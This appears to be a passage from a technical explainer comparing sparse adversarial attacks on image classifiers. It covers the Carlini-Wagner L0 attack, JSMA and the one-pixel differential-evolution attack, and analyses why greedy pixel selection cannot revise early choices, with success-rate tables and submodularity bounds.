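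One weakness of the score is that it uses the gradient at a single point to judge the effect of undoing a pixel's whole change, which may be large. Carlini and Wagner found that the target's logit was close to linear on the straight path from an image to its adversarial example, with a correlation above 0.9. This supports the method when all the pixels move back together, but it is weaker evidence about moving one pixel back alone.

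The score also measures only how much a pixel contributes to the current solution. If that pixel is removed, the next round can recolour the others to compensate, so even a high-scoring pixel may be easy to replace. A pixel with a low score may still be needed later.

### What the released code does

Carlini's released code for the L0 attack, *l0_attack.py*, differs from the paper's description in several details. The page *Robust Neural Network Attacks* presents the release as the code for the paper (Carlini, 2016). The code multiplies the absolute change by the absolute gradient, so the lowest score does belong to the least useful pixel. But it takes the gradient of the whole L2 objective, including the distance term, and with respect to the tanh variable $w_i$ instead of the pixel value.

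Using $w_i$ lowers the scores of very dark and very bright pixels, because a change in $w_i$ barely affects their values. If the objective is equally sensitive to the values of two pixels, the gradient with respect to $w_i$ is about one twenty-fifth as large for a pixel at 0.99 as for one at 0.5. A pixel such as C in the table can therefore get a low score and be removed early, even though changing it helps the attack.

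For colour images, the code adds up the changes to the three channels before it takes the absolute value. If a pixel's red value rises by 0.3 and its blue value falls by 0.3, the changes cancel and the pixel's score is zero, however much the classifier responds to the new colour. Villalba's (2020) version for a speech-processing toolkit, *Source code for hyperion.torch.adv_attacks.carlini_wagner_l0*, avoids this problem by adding up the absolute changes.

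The paper's formula removes one pixel per round, but the code can remove several. It goes through the allowed pixels from the lowest score upward and fixes each one until it meets either of two limits:

- It has just fixed a pixel with a score above 0.01.
- It has fixed at least $0.3\sqrt{n}$ pixels in this round, where $n$ is the number of pixels currently changed.

The second limit allows six removals when 400 pixels are changed, three when 100 are, and one when 11 or fewer are. The first limit often applies sooner. According to a comment in Villalba's code, the first limit makes the attack remove only one element at a time, which was too slow for speech. *AutoAdversary* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022), which presents a later sparse attack, describes the Carlini-Wagner method as fixing "a few least important pixels" in each iteration.

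The code also stops each inner attack at the first image classified as the target by a small margin, without searching further for the smallest L2 change. It tries up to 1,000 optimisation steps for each value of $c$. The first value is 0.001, and the attack gives up once $c$ exceeds two million. By default, each round starts with the value of $c$ that worked in the previous round, so $c$ never decreases during a run.

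### What the attack can and cannot take back

The attack can revise the colour of any pixel it has not yet fixed. It can brighten a pixel in one round and make it darker than the original in the next. It can also return a pixel to its original value and change it again later.

Once the Carlini-Wagner L0 attack removes a pixel by fixing it at its original value, no later round can change that pixel, even if the remaining pixels turn out to depend on it. JSMA has the opposite restriction, since it cannot drop a pixel that it has included.

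Carlini and Wagner describe the final set of pixels as "minimal (but possibly not minimum)", but the procedure does not guarantee even a minimal set. The attack stops at the first failure, after trying to remove only the lowest-scoring pixel of those remaining. A pixel with a higher score might still have been removable.

The released code may remove two or more pixels in its last removal step. If the next inner attack fails, the code returns the previous image without testing whether it could have removed just one of those pixels.

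The inner attack can fail even when the remaining pixels are enough to produce an adversarial example, because gradient descent can get stuck at a poor solution. To reduce this risk, Carlini and Wagner start their separate L2 attack from several random points, but the released L0 code starts each search only from the previous solution. The whole run ends the first time a search fails, even if another starting point might have worked.

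### The comparison with JSMA

Carlini and Wagner compared their attack with JSMA on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10. Their undefended networks correctly classified 99.5% of the MNIST and 80% of the CIFAR-10 test images. For JSMA, they used the implementation in CleverHans, a library of attacks, after making it 50 times faster. They counted a run as successful if it reached the target label, no matter how many pixels it changed.

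The table shows the average number of changes for the easiest target label, a random one and the hardest one.

| Attack | MNIST: easiest | MNIST: random | MNIST: hardest | CIFAR-10: easiest | CIFAR-10: random | CIFAR-10: hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner L0 | 8.5 | 16 | 33 | 5.9 | 13 | 24 |
| JSMA with logits | 20 | 56 | 180 | 20 | 58 | 150 |
| JSMA with probabilities | 17 | 45 | 100 | 25 | 110 | 240 |

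With a random target, JSMA changed about three times as many pixels as the Carlini-Wagner L0 attack on MNIST, and four to eight times as many on CIFAR-10. The gap was smallest for easy targets on MNIST, where the better version of JSMA changed twice as many.

Every attack succeeded in every run except JSMA with logits, which reached the hardest MNIST target in only 98% of cases. The Carlini-Wagner attack is a minimum-norm attack that begins with all the pixels allowed, so a run counts as a success once the first L2 attack works, however many pixels it ends up changing. With a budget of 16 pixels, many of the same runs would count as failures.

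On ImageNet, the attack changed an average of 48 pixels when any wrong label would do, 410 for a random target and 5,200 for the label to which the network gave the lowest probability. The images have 89,401 pixels, so these averages are about 0.05%, 0.5% and 6% of the image. The network and the attack were the same in all three cases, so the differences come from the choice of target alone. JSMA could not run on images of this size, so the ImageNet results cannot be used to compare how well the two attacks choose pixels.

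### What else differs between the two attacks

The comparison does not isolate the effect of search direction, because the attacks also differ in other ways, most obviously in how they choose colours. JSMA pushes every chosen pixel to the same extreme, whereas the Carlini-Wagner attack can brighten some pixels, darken others and adjust all of them together. A set of 16 pixels may be enough to fool the classifier with carefully chosen values, but not when every pixel is white. JSMA could then need more pixels even if it had first picked the same 16.

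The Carlini-Wagner attack's objective is also different: to raise the target class's logit above the highest competing logit, whereas JSMA's score gives all the other classes equal weight. It also takes far more computation, with up to 1,000 gradient steps for each value of $c$ in each round, while JSMA computes one Jacobian for each pair of pixels it changes.

On colour images, JSMA counts each changed channel separately, while the Carlini-Wagner attack can change all three channels of a pixel and count that as one change. Carlini and Wagner say they used both counts when comparing their attack with JSMA, but their results table gives only one number per case, without saying which count it is. If JSMA's average of 58 on CIFAR-10 is a channel count, those channels could belong to as few as 19.3 pixels on average. JSMA would then need only about 1.5 times as many pixels as the Carlini-Wagner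 attack, instead of 4.5 times. The MNIST results do not have this problem because each pixel has only one channel.

Li and colleagues call each of the three channels at a position a separate pixel. Carlini's code counts whole pixels by default and has an option, marked as not recommended, to count channels separately.

### Later tests found a smaller gap

Combey and colleagues ran the original Carlini-Wagner code on their own CIFAR-10 network, using the first 100 correctly classified images and every wrong label as a target. The attack succeeded in 99.89% of the runs, with an average L0 distance of 24.97. In their main experiment on the same network, JSMA averaged 46.13, less than twice the Carlini-Wagner average, and Taylor JSMA averaged 37.45.

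These averages are only roughly comparable. The JSMA runs covered 8,381 images instead of 100, and JSMA's average would probably have been higher without the 56-step limit. The units may also differ, since the JSMA figures count channels and the Carlini-Wagner code counts pixels by default. Still, Taylor JSMA uses the same forward selection as JSMA and got closer to the Carlini-Wagner result just by scoring pixels better.

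The gap was smaller still in their untargeted test on the GTSRB traffic signs:

| Attack | Success rate | Average L0 distance | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner L0 | 97.81% | 13.56 | 260,751 |
| Maximal JSMA, weighted | 99.37% | 15.52 | 6,302 |
| Maximal JSMA | 98.44% | 18.99 | 7,470 |
| Taylor JSMA, untargeted | 96.87% | 15.86 | 660 |

On this network, the weighted Maximal JSMA needed on average at most two more changes than the Carlini-Wagner attack and succeeded slightly more often, although it never restores a changed value. Forward selection thus needed only slightly more changes than backward elimination once it had a better score and more freedom in how to change each pixel.

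The Carlini-Wagner attack made slightly fewer changes but needed much more computation. It took more than four minutes per traffic sign, about 41 times as long as the weighted Maximal JSMA. On CIFAR-10, it took about an hour and a half to attack one image with nine targets, while the weighted and Taylor versions of JSMA took 100 seconds. Carlini and Wagner had reported that their L0 attack was only 2 to 10 times slower than their optimised JSMA. They gave no exact times because they had parallelised only some of the attacks and considered such a comparison unfair.

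## Is the one-pixel attack greedy?

The one-pixel attack is greedy only in how it decides which candidates to keep. It works on 400 candidate one-pixel changes at once and can move each of them to a different pixel in every round, whereas JSMA builds up a set of pixels and the Carlini-Wagner L0 attack cuts one down. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) presented it in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* as a black-box attack that needs only the classifier's output probabilities.

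### How differential evolution searches for a pixel

Differential evolution is an optimisation method that keeps a population of candidate solutions and makes new ones by combining old ones. In the one-pixel attack, a candidate is a list of five numbers: the pixel's two coordinates and its new red, green and blue values. The candidate (10, 12, 200, 40, 90) gives the pixel in column 10 and row 12 the colour (200, 40, 90), on a scale from 0 to 255. The attack scores a candidate by making that change to the original image and running the classifier on the result.

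```
candidates = 400 random one-pixel changes
score all candidates

repeat up to 100 times:
    for each candidate i:
        pick three random candidates r1, r2, r3
        child i = r1 + 0.5 * (r2 - r3)
    score all 400 children
    for each i:
        keep child i if it scores better than candidate i,
        otherwise keep candidate i
    stop early if the best score passes a threshold
```

The attack starts with pixel positions spread evenly over the image and colours drawn from a normal distribution centred on mid-grey. In a targeted attack, the score is the probability of the target class, and the run stops once this exceeds 50%. On ImageNet, where Su and colleagues ran only untargeted attacks, the score is the probability of the correct class. The attack tries to lower this and stops once it falls below 5%.

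Suppose the three random candidates are (10, 12, 200, 40, 90), (14, 20, 120, 80, 30) and (8, 18, 60, 100, 50). Half the difference between the second and the third is (3, 1, 30, −10, −10). Adding this to the first gives the child (13, 13, 230, 30, 80), which changes a different pixel to a different colour.

The formula in the paper has a plus sign where the pseudocode above has a minus. With a plus, the same three candidates would produce (21, 31, 290, 130, 130), whose red value is out of range. Children would tend to land far from all their parents, even when the parents were all close to the same good pixel. The plus is probably a misprint. *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2018) repeats it but describes the step as the scaled difference between two candidates. *ColorFD* (2026), a later attack on object detectors, uses a variant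 of the formula that subtracts.

Many versions of differential evolution also have a crossover step, which copies some of the numbers in candidate $i$ into child $i$. Su and colleagues leave this step out of the one-pixel attack, so a child need not resemble the candidate it competes with. For example, candidate 7 may change a pixel in the top left corner, and the child that replaces it may change one in the bottom right.

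A full run takes 400 evaluations for the first population and 400 for each of the 100 generations, or 40,400 in total. Early stopping reduces this. Su and colleagues report averages of 12,400 to 20,000 evaluations on three CIFAR-10 networks and 25,600 on AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier.

### Which part is greedy

The replacement rule is greedy because a child survives only if it scores better than the candidate it would replace. The attack never accepts a worse candidate, even if doing so could lead to a better one later.

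However, any generation can change the choice of pixel, because the position is a variable like the colour. When a candidate moves to a new position, the old pixel returns to its original value, which never happens in JSMA. With a budget of one pixel, there are also no later choices for an early mistake to spoil.

Su and colleagues chose differential evolution partly because they expected it to be "relatively less subject to local minima" than gradient descent or greedy search. A local minimum is a solution that no small change improves, although a better one exists elsewhere. They expected this because of the large population and the rule that each child competes with only one candidate, which stops a few good candidates from taking over immediately. They did not run a greedy attack for comparison.

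Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2025), in *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*, provide some evidence for this expectation. They attacked 1,000 random ImageNet images with differential evolution and with a method that randomly changes a single candidate and keeps the result if it scores better. The second method has a similar replacement rule to differential evolution but no population.

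| Network | Query limit | Success with differential evolution | Success with a single candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 10,000 | 7.1% | 4.3% |
| VGG-16 | 10,000 | 11.1% | 4.8% |
| AlexNet | 40,000 | 15.4% | 5.9% |

When the single-candidate search succeeded on InceptionV3 or VGG-16, it took about 30 queries on average. It must have gained very little from the other 9,970 queries, which suggests it got stuck early on most images. The two methods also make their random changes differently, so the gap may not be due entirely to the population.

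A population can get stuck too. The size of each step depends on how far apart the candidates are, so the steps shrink as the candidates gather in one place. If all 400 end up on the same pixel, every difference in position is zero and no child can move to another pixel, even though no rule forbids it. Su and colleagues do not report how often their populations converged too early, but they expect that more generations or a larger population would raise the success rate.

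*Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Zarzecki and Arabas, 2026) provides further evidence that attacks have many local optima, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. Zarzecki and Arabas ran a simple local search many times on each image and found that different random seeds led to different adversarial examples. Their search can change every pixel, and its first phase stops as soon as the label changes. Runs could therefore end in different places just because they crossed the boundary between two classes at different points.

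### Success rates on CIFAR-10

Su and colleagues tested the attack on two versions of the CIFAR-10 test set. The first, from the competition site Kaggle, contains 300,000 images, many with changes such as rotation, blurring, clipping or a few random bad pixels. The second is the original. The table shows how often the attack changed an image's label to any other label, using 500 images per network.

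| Network | Kaggle set | Original test set |
|---|---|---|
| All Convolutional Network | 68.71% | 22.60% |
| Network in Network | 72.85% | 35.20% |
| VGG16 | 63.53% | 31.40% |

The higher figures are better known. The abstract of the one-pixel paper leads with 68.36%, the average of the Kaggle column. Akhtar and Mian's survey gives 70.97%, which does not appear in the current version of the paper.

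Su and colleagues suggest that the attack did worse on the original images because the networks classified them more accurately and with more confidence. An image classified with low confidence has a smaller margin, so changing a single pixel is more likely to change the predicted class.

The images were also chosen differently. The attack was run only on correctly classified images from the original set, but on the Kaggle set it was also run on misclassified images, with the network's prediction treated as the true label. This difference can explain only a small part of the gap. The networks classified about 85% to 88% of the Kaggle images correctly, so even if the attack succeeded on every misclassified image, it must also have succeeded on roughly 57% to 69% of the rest.

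A third difference is the criterion for success. For the Kaggle images, Su and colleagues ran nine targeted attacks per image, one for each wrong label, and counted a success if any of them worked. For the original images, they report both this count and the result of a direct untargeted attack. The two are close: 22.67% and 22.60% for the All Convolutional Network, 32.00% and 35.20% for Network in Network, and 30.33% and 31.40% for VGG16. The counting method therefore probably matters little, although the targeted runs on the original images used a smaller population and fewer generations.

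Between the experiments, Su and colleagues also removed a pooling layer from Network in Network and a normalisation step from the All Convolutional Network, so it is impossible to say exactly how much of the drop comes from the images. The original test set is still the better guide to ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and the attack failed on about two thirds or more of them.

The paper's comparison of differential evolution with random search on the Kaggle set is hard to interpret because it describes the random search in two ways. Random search succeeded on 49.70% of the images for the All Convolutional Network, 41.72% for Network in Network and 15.57% for VGG16. The paper states that both methods had 80,000 evaluations, but it also describes the random search as 100 attempts per image. Random search would have tried each of the 1,024 pixels about 78 times on average with 80,000 attempts, but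 would have missed most of them with 100. If it had only 100 attempts, part of differential evolution's advantage comes from its much larger number of queries.

### Success rates on ImageNet

On ImageNet, the attack changed AlexNet's label for 16.04% of a sample of only 150 images, or about 24 images. When it succeeded, the new label had an average probability of only 22.91%, because the attack was scored on lowering the correct class's probability, not on raising that of any particular wrong class.

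The images were 227 by 227 pixels, about 50 times as many as in a CIFAR-10 image, but Su and colleagues kept the same population size and number of generations. The lower success rate could mean that one pixel matters less in a large image, that the search covered too little of the image, or both.

On a larger sample, Roith and colleagues found a success rate of 15.4% for AlexNet, close to the original result. They also tried consensus-based optimisation, which, like differential evolution, moves a population of candidates. It succeeded on 15.0% of the images for AlexNet, 11.0% for VGG-16 and 7.5% for InceptionV3, all within half a percentage point of differential evolution's rate. Because the two methods agree so closely, their rates may be near the true share of images that can be misclassified after a one-pixel change, but both could also be missing the same difficult cases.

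The attack used most of its computation on images where it failed. Half of the successful runs against AlexNet finished within 785 queries, while the average over all runs was 34,420.

These figures do not support the claim in *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) that changing one pixel can "reliably" cause high-confidence errors. The review covers 32 studies, finds that the field relies too heavily on toy benchmarks, and lists the vulnerability of transformers, a newer type of network, as a topic for future research. Roith and colleagues ran their tests recently, but the three networks they attacked with single pixels date from 2012 to 2015, so the success rates above may not hold for current image classifiers.

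### Trying every pixel instead

With a budget of one pixel, an attacker can try every position. On a 32 by 32 image, testing each pixel with the eight extreme colours (every channel fully on or off) takes 8,192 queries. Croce and Hein's CornerSearch attack begins with this test.

A full run of differential evolution takes about five times as many queries. The difference is larger for targeted attacks. Each query returns the probabilities of all the classes, so the same 8,192 queries test all nine wrong labels, while differential evolution would need a separate full run for each label, or 363,600 queries in total.

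Enumeration also cannot settle on the wrong pixel, since it tries them all. But it tests only eight of the roughly 16.8 million possible colours. If a pixel changes the label only when it is a certain shade of orange, enumeration misses it and differential evolution might find it. A failed enumeration does rule out one-pixel attacks with the eight extreme colours on that image, while a failed run of differential evolution doesn't rule out even those attacks.

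For a larger image of 224 by 224 pixels, however, trying every extreme colour at every pixel takes 401,408 queries, about ten times the largest limit that Roith and colleagues allowed. They point out that this number is a sensible limit for any one-pixel search that uses only extreme colours, because a search that needs more queries would be worse than trying every option.

### Three and five pixels

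The method extends to more pixels by making each candidate longer, with 15 numbers for three pixels and 25 for five. The search still does not add pixels one at a time, because every child has new values for all its pixels. All the positions can change in any generation, so the attack makes no irreversible choices like JSMA's.

Changing every pixel at once can also discard improvements. Suppose a five-pixel candidate has four useful pixels and one useless one. The ideal move would replace only the useless pixel, but without crossover each child also gets new positions and colours for the other four. The attack accepts or rejects the child as a whole, so it may reject a child with a better fifth pixel because the other four got worse.

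The search space also grows, from 8,192 one-pixel changes to about 91 billion three-pixel changes on a CIFAR-10 image, counting only extreme colours. Su and colleagues still limited the search to 100 generations of 400 candidates for every pixel budget.

| Pixels | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.82% | 68.71% |
| 3 | 40.57% | 86.53% |
| 5 | 44.00% | 86.34% |

These results are for 500 Kaggle images. According to the text, all three rows come from the All Convolutional Network, although a table caption lists Network in Network for the five-pixel results.

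Untargeted success rose a great deal when the attack went from one pixel to three, but fell slightly when it went from three to five. A perfect search could not do worse with five pixels than with three, because it could leave two of the five at their original colours. If the network and the images were the same in both tests, the drop is about one image in 500, and the search must have missed at least one solution. The lack of improvement also suggests that the search was not making full use of the extra pixels.

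In their 2018 paper, Su and colleagues studied five-pixel attacks in more detail. They changed the score to also penalise large colour changes, with a weight of 0.75 on the size of the change and 0.25 on the probability of the correct class. The attack succeeded on 72.29% of CIFAR-10 images for the All Convolutional Network, 78.24% for Network in Network and 61.28% for VGG16. On AlexNet, the attack succeeded on 26.69% of 250 ImageNet images with the same settings, and on 31.87% with smaller steps. Because of the penalty, these rates are a poor measure of how often the attack would succeed if it could change five pixels by any amount.

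The runs used all 40,000 evaluations on average, but this doesn't show that the attack needed them. A run could stop early only if its score fell below 0.007, which would require the average change to a pixel, summed over the three colour channels, to be less than about 2.4 brightness levels. Almost no successful attack could meet this condition.

The same paper tested whether it would help to add crossover, which exchanged either positions or colours between a candidate and its child. Across nine combinations of crossover rates, the success rate stayed between 70.86% and 72.29%, and it was highest with the least crossover. Su and colleagues conclude that a successful change depends on a particular colour at a particular position, so neither is much use without the other.

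*Pixle* (2022) ran the five-pixel version with a much smaller limit of about 5,100 iterations. On CIFAR-10, it reports success on 64.7% of images for ResNet18 and 84.5% for VGG11, a large difference between networks with the same dataset and iteration limit. On ImageNet, it reports success on 47.7% of images for ResNet50.

### Why one pixel can change the label

Each unit in a convolutional network reads only a small patch of the layer below, so the effect of changing a single pixel might fade from layer to layer. *Understanding the One-pixel Attack* (Vargas and Su, 2019) tested whether it does, using propagation maps, which show how much each layer's output differs between the original and the altered image.

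In a successful attack on a ResNet, the difference started as a small spot and spread from layer to layer, until it strongly affected more than a quarter of the last layer's map. In one failed attack, the difference spread just as strongly, but the network's confidence in the correct class fell only from 100% to 99%. The average maps for 318 successful and 682 failed attacks looked much alike. The main distinction was that successful attacks tended to change pixels nearer the centre of the image.

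Vargas and Su also tested how much the pixel's exact position matters. They attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and, for each successful attack, made the same change at a randomly chosen neighbour of the original pixel. They repeated this with a pixel chosen from anywhere in the image.

| | ResNet | LeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original attack succeeds | 33% | 59% |
| Same change works on a neighbouring pixel | 31.3% | 33.1% |
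| Same change works on a random pixel | 3.1% | 4.9% |

The last two rows are shares of the successful attacks. A neighbouring pixel was about seven to ten times as likely to work as a random one. Vargas and Su attribute this to receptive fields, the patches of the image that feed into each of the network's units. Two neighbouring pixels feed into many of the same units, so changing either has a similar effect. They conclude that the weakness lies in receptive fields and that neighbouring pixels are equally vulnerable. The second conclusion is too strong, because moving the change by one pixel made the attack fail about two times out of three.

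This clustering helps explain why differential evolution works on this problem. Once candidates have gathered near a good pixel, the search can find others nearby. If good pixels were scattered at random, a small step from one would be no better than a fresh guess. However, the clusters are small, and Roith and colleagues describe the one-pixel problem as having only weak structure for a search to follow. The search can easily miss a cluster that covers only a few of the 50,000 pixels in an ImageNet image.

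## Why can an early wrong choice not be undone, and what does it cost?

The one-pixel attack can move its pixel at any time. JSMA never restores a pixel it has changed, and the Carlini-Wagner L0 attack never reopens a pixel it has fixed, so the sets of pixels within each of their runs are nested. JSMA's set of changed pixels after five steps contains its set after four, and each set of pixels that a Carlini-Wagner run may change lies inside the previous one.

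The best set of pixels to change may not contain the best smaller set. For example, the best single pixel may not belong to the best pair. When that happens, an attack that only adds pixels to the set, or only removes them, cannot reach the best set of every size in one run, however well it scores the pixels.

The same problem arises in feature selection, where a statistician looks for the few input variables that best predict an outcome. Somol, Pudil and colleagues (1999) call this problem the "nesting effect" in *Adaptive floating search methods in feature selection* and note that it affects both forward selection and backward elimination.

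### Updating scores does not revise choices

After each step, JSMA and the Carlini-Wagner L0 attack compute new scores to choose the next step, but neither can change which pixels it has already added or removed.

Some attacks do not re-evaluate their ranking after each change. GreedyPixel, which *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* includes in its comparisons, works through the pixels in an order set by the gradient at the original image. *LP-BFGS Attack* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2022) selects all the colour channels it may change before changing any of them. It scores each channel by how much it contributes to the current label, keeps the highest-scoring ones and then optimises only their values.

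Fixing the support early lets LP-BFGS use approximate second derivatives, whose matrix would take up 144 gigabytes if it covered every value of a 256 by 256 colour image. But the scores used to pick the support describe the original image. Each score is a value's distance from a baseline image multiplied by an average gradient, so if the baseline is black, every black pixel scores zero, even if turning it white would change the label.

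### A wrong pixel that stays in

Suppose an image has a margin of 10 and only three pixels matter. The gain of a support is how far the margin falls when the attack gives the pixels in it their best colours.

| Pixels changed | Gain | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| a | 6 | 4 |
| b | 5 | 5 |
| c | 5 | 5 |
| a, b | 8 | 2 |
| a, c | 8 | 2 |
| b, c | 11 | −1 |
| a, b, c | 12 | −2 |

Forward selection picks a first, then b (which ties with c), then c. It needs three pixels, although b and c alone are enough. With a budget of two pixels, it fails at a margin of 2, but it would have succeeded if it had swapped a for c.

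Recomputing the scores does not help here. After the attack changes a, they correctly show that b and c would each add 2, but not that changing b and c together, without a, would gain 11. Testing whether to restore a does not help either. With a and b changed, restoring a raises the margin from 2 to 5, so a looks useful until c replaces it.

JSMA's search over pairs would not solve this problem, because it adds derivatives computed for each pixel separately. Adding the single-pixel gains gives 11 for a and b and 10 for b and c, which ranks the two pairs in the wrong order. To find the right pair, the attack would have to run the classifier on every pair, more than half a million runs for a 32 by 32 image.

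A minimum-norm attack could repair its result after succeeding with all three pixels. It could restore each one in turn and check whether the label is still wrong, which would show that a is unnecessary. With a budget of two pixels, however, the attack never succeeds, so it has no result to repair.

Another remedy is to restart from a different first pixel. A run that started with b would choose c next, because c would add 6 and a would add only 3.

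### A useful pixel that stays out

Backward elimination can make the opposite mistake. Here the margin again starts at 10, with different pixels:

| Pixels changed | Gain | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| a | 6 | 4 |
| b | 6 | 4 |
| d | 11 | −1 |
| a, b | 12 | −2 |
| a, d | 11.5 | −1.5 |
| b, d | 11.5 | −1.5 |
| a, b, d | 13 | −3 |

Backward elimination starts from all three pixels and removes d first, because that raises the margin the least. It then has to stop, since removing either a or b would raise the margin to 4. It ends with two pixels, although d alone is enough. This happens because d, the strongest pixel on its own, adds little while a and b are both present.

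Neither forward selection nor backward elimination is safer in general. Forward selection would choose d immediately and stop. In the earlier example, backward elimination would first remove a and end with b and c, the best answer.

To recover from the loss of d, the attack could replace a with d and then drop b. The replacement raises the margin from −2 to −1.5, so a rule that accepts only moves that lower the margin would reject it. A rule that only requires the image to stay misclassified would allow both moves. *Forward-Backward Greedy Algorithms for Atomic Norm Regularization* (2014), which covers sparse problems in signal processing, describes a method that similarly may remove an element even when this makes the objective slightly worse, because the aim is a simpler solution.

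### Cause one: pixels interact

Greedy search fails in both examples because the gain from changing two pixels together is not the sum of their separate gains. A single unit in a network can produce this kind of interaction. For two pixel values $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1, a ReLU unit that computes $\max(0, u + v - 1)$ outputs 0 if one pixel is white and the other black, and 1 if both are white. Other units may respond fully to either pixel alone, which makes the second one redundant.

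Interactions can also arise when every logit is perfectly linear, because the margin depends on whichever wrong class is currently highest. The gains for a, b and c above could come from a classifier with two wrong classes:

| Pixels changed | Lead over class 1 | Lead over class 2 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| a | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| b | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| c | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| a, b | 2 | 4 | 2 |
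| a, c | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| b, c | 6 | −1 | −1 |
| a, b, c | 0 | −2 | −2 |

The lead over a wrong class is the correct class's logit minus that class's logit, and the margin is the smaller of the two leads. Pixel a reduces the lead over class 1 by 6 and the lead over class 2 by 1. Pixels b and c each reduce the lead over class 1 by 2 and the lead over class 2 by 6. These effects add up exactly, but forward selection still starts towards class 1, although class 2 takes fewer pixels to reach.

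Running a separate targeted attack for each class would avoid this mistake, because b and c are the two best pixels for reaching class 2. The example is also consistent with Barceló and colleagues' exact ranking method for linear models, because their models have only two output classes.

### Cause two: the gradient misjudges a pixel

An attack can also choose a wrong pixel when the gains do add up. Suppose the margin is 10 and the true gains are 2 for a, 6 for b and 5 for c. The gradient predicts the gains for b and c correctly but predicts 8 for a. An attack that picks the pixel with the highest predicted gain changes a first, then b, then c, and the margin goes from 10 to 8, 2 and −3. Changing only b and c would have been enough, but with a budget of two pixels this attack fails.

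In this case the best supports are nested: b, then b and c, then all three. So forward selection with the true gains would have found the best support of every size. The mistake comes from the prediction, and it persists because the attack cannot remove a.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* derives its limit of $\lambda C/2$ on such errors from a sharper one, which depends on the size of the change. If the attack changes pixel $i$ by $v$ and leaves the others as they are, then

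$$\big|\Delta m - \langle g_i, v\rangle\big| \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_i \|v\|^2}{2} \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_i C}{2}.$$

Here $\Delta m$ is the true change in the margin, $g_i$ is the gradient of the margin with respect to the pixel's channels before the change, $\langle g_i, v\rangle$ is the first-order prediction, and $C$ is the number of colour channels. Moving the pixel's colour by a distance $r$ changes its gradient by at most $\lambda_i r$.

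In the proof, the pixel moves from its old colour to its new one. After a fraction $t$ of the way, the gradient differs from its starting value by at most $\lambda_i t \|v\|$. This bound averages $\lambda_i \|v\|/2$ over the path, and multiplying by the path's length, $\|v\|$, gives $\lambda_i \|v\|^2/2$. No channel can change by more than 1, so $\|v\|^2$ is at most $C$.

Pixel a could reach this limit exactly. Suppose it is a black pixel in a grey image, and brightening it by $t$ lowers the margin by $8t - 6t^2$. The margin first falls at a rate of 8, so the predicted drop for a full change to white ($t = 1$) is 8, but the true drop is 2. The slope changes by 12 over the full change, so $\lambda = 12$ and the largest possible error is 6, which equals the error here.

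The same paper shows that the predicted order of two pixels is certain to be right if their predicted gains differ by more than $(\lambda_i + \lambda_{i'})C/2$. If b's effect is linear, its $\lambda$ is zero, so the predictions for a and b would have to differ by more than 6, but they differ by only 2.

The effect of a smaller change is easier to predict, since halving the change cuts the largest possible prediction error to a quarter. But making a change smaller does not reduce the L0 distance, so a sparse attack has little reason to do it.

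The bound explains why predictions fail, but an attacker cannot easily calculate it because $\lambda_i$ is usually unknown. The gradient of a ReLU network can also jump, which no finite $\lambda_i$ can bound, so the paper treats $\lambda_i$ as an approximate local measure of smoothness. The bound also covers changes to only one pixel at a time, so it does not account for interactions between pixels.

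If the gradient overrates pixel a, running the classifier on the changed image before accepting a would reveal its true gain of 2. That test would not help in the earlier example, where a really is the best single pixel. Being able to remove a later would help in both cases.

### When is greedy search safe?

If the pixels' gains are additive, the best $k$ pixels are the $k$ with the largest gains, as in the linear models of Barceló and colleagues. Greedy search then finds the best support of every size as long as the attack ranks the pixels correctly, even if its predicted gains are wrong. Forward selection adds the pixels with the largest gains first, and backward elimination starts by removing those with the smallest.

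Forward selection also has a guarantee under a weaker condition called submodularity, which means that a pixel never helps more after other pixels have changed. If $G(S)$ is the gain of support $S$, the condition is

$$G(A \cup \{i\}) - G(A) \;\ge\; G(B \cup \{i\}) - G(B) \quad \text{whenever } A \subseteq B \text{ and } i \notin B.$$

Suppose also that $G(\varnothing) = 0$, that adding a pixel never lowers the gain, and that the attack uses the true gains. If the best support of $k$ pixels has gain $G^*$, forward selection with $k$ pixels reaches a gain of at least $(1 - 1/e)\,G^*$, or about 63% of the best.

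The proof bounds the gap between $G^*$ and the current gain. Adding all $k$ pixels of the best support at once would close this gap. By submodularity, the gains from adding each pixel separately sum to at least the gap, so at least one pixel closes $1/k$ of it or more. Each greedy step therefore leaves at most $1 - 1/k$ of the gap, and after $k$ steps at most $(1 - 1/k)^k \le 1/e$ of it remains.

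The attack can still fail when forward selection is guaranteed 63% of the best gain. If the margin is 10 and the best support gains 11, forward selection is only certain to gain 6.95. The best gain would have to exceed 15.8 to guarantee success. A minimum-norm attack can continue past $k$ pixels, and the same argument limits how many extra pixels it needs. If ten pixels can gain 11, forward selection needs at most 24 in total to gain more than 10.

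Weak submodularity allows a limited amount of interaction. Its ratio $\gamma$ is the largest number, up to 1, such that

$$\sum_{i \in S} \big[G(L \cup \{i\}) - G(L)\big] \;\ge\; \gamma\,\big[G(L \cup S) - G(L)\big]$$

for every support $L$ and every separate set $S$ of at most $k$ pixels. The same proof then guarantees $(1 - e^{-\gamma})\,G^*$. In the example with a, b and c, once the attack has changed a, the other two pixels add 2 each but 6 together. This makes $\gamma = 4/6$, and the guarantee is about 49% of the best gain. Forward selection actually reaches 8 out of 11, or 73%, and still fails with a budget of two.

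These guarantees do not apply to backward elimination. If a, b and d together gained 12 instead of 13, the gains in that example would be submodular, but backward elimination would still remove d first and end with two pixels.

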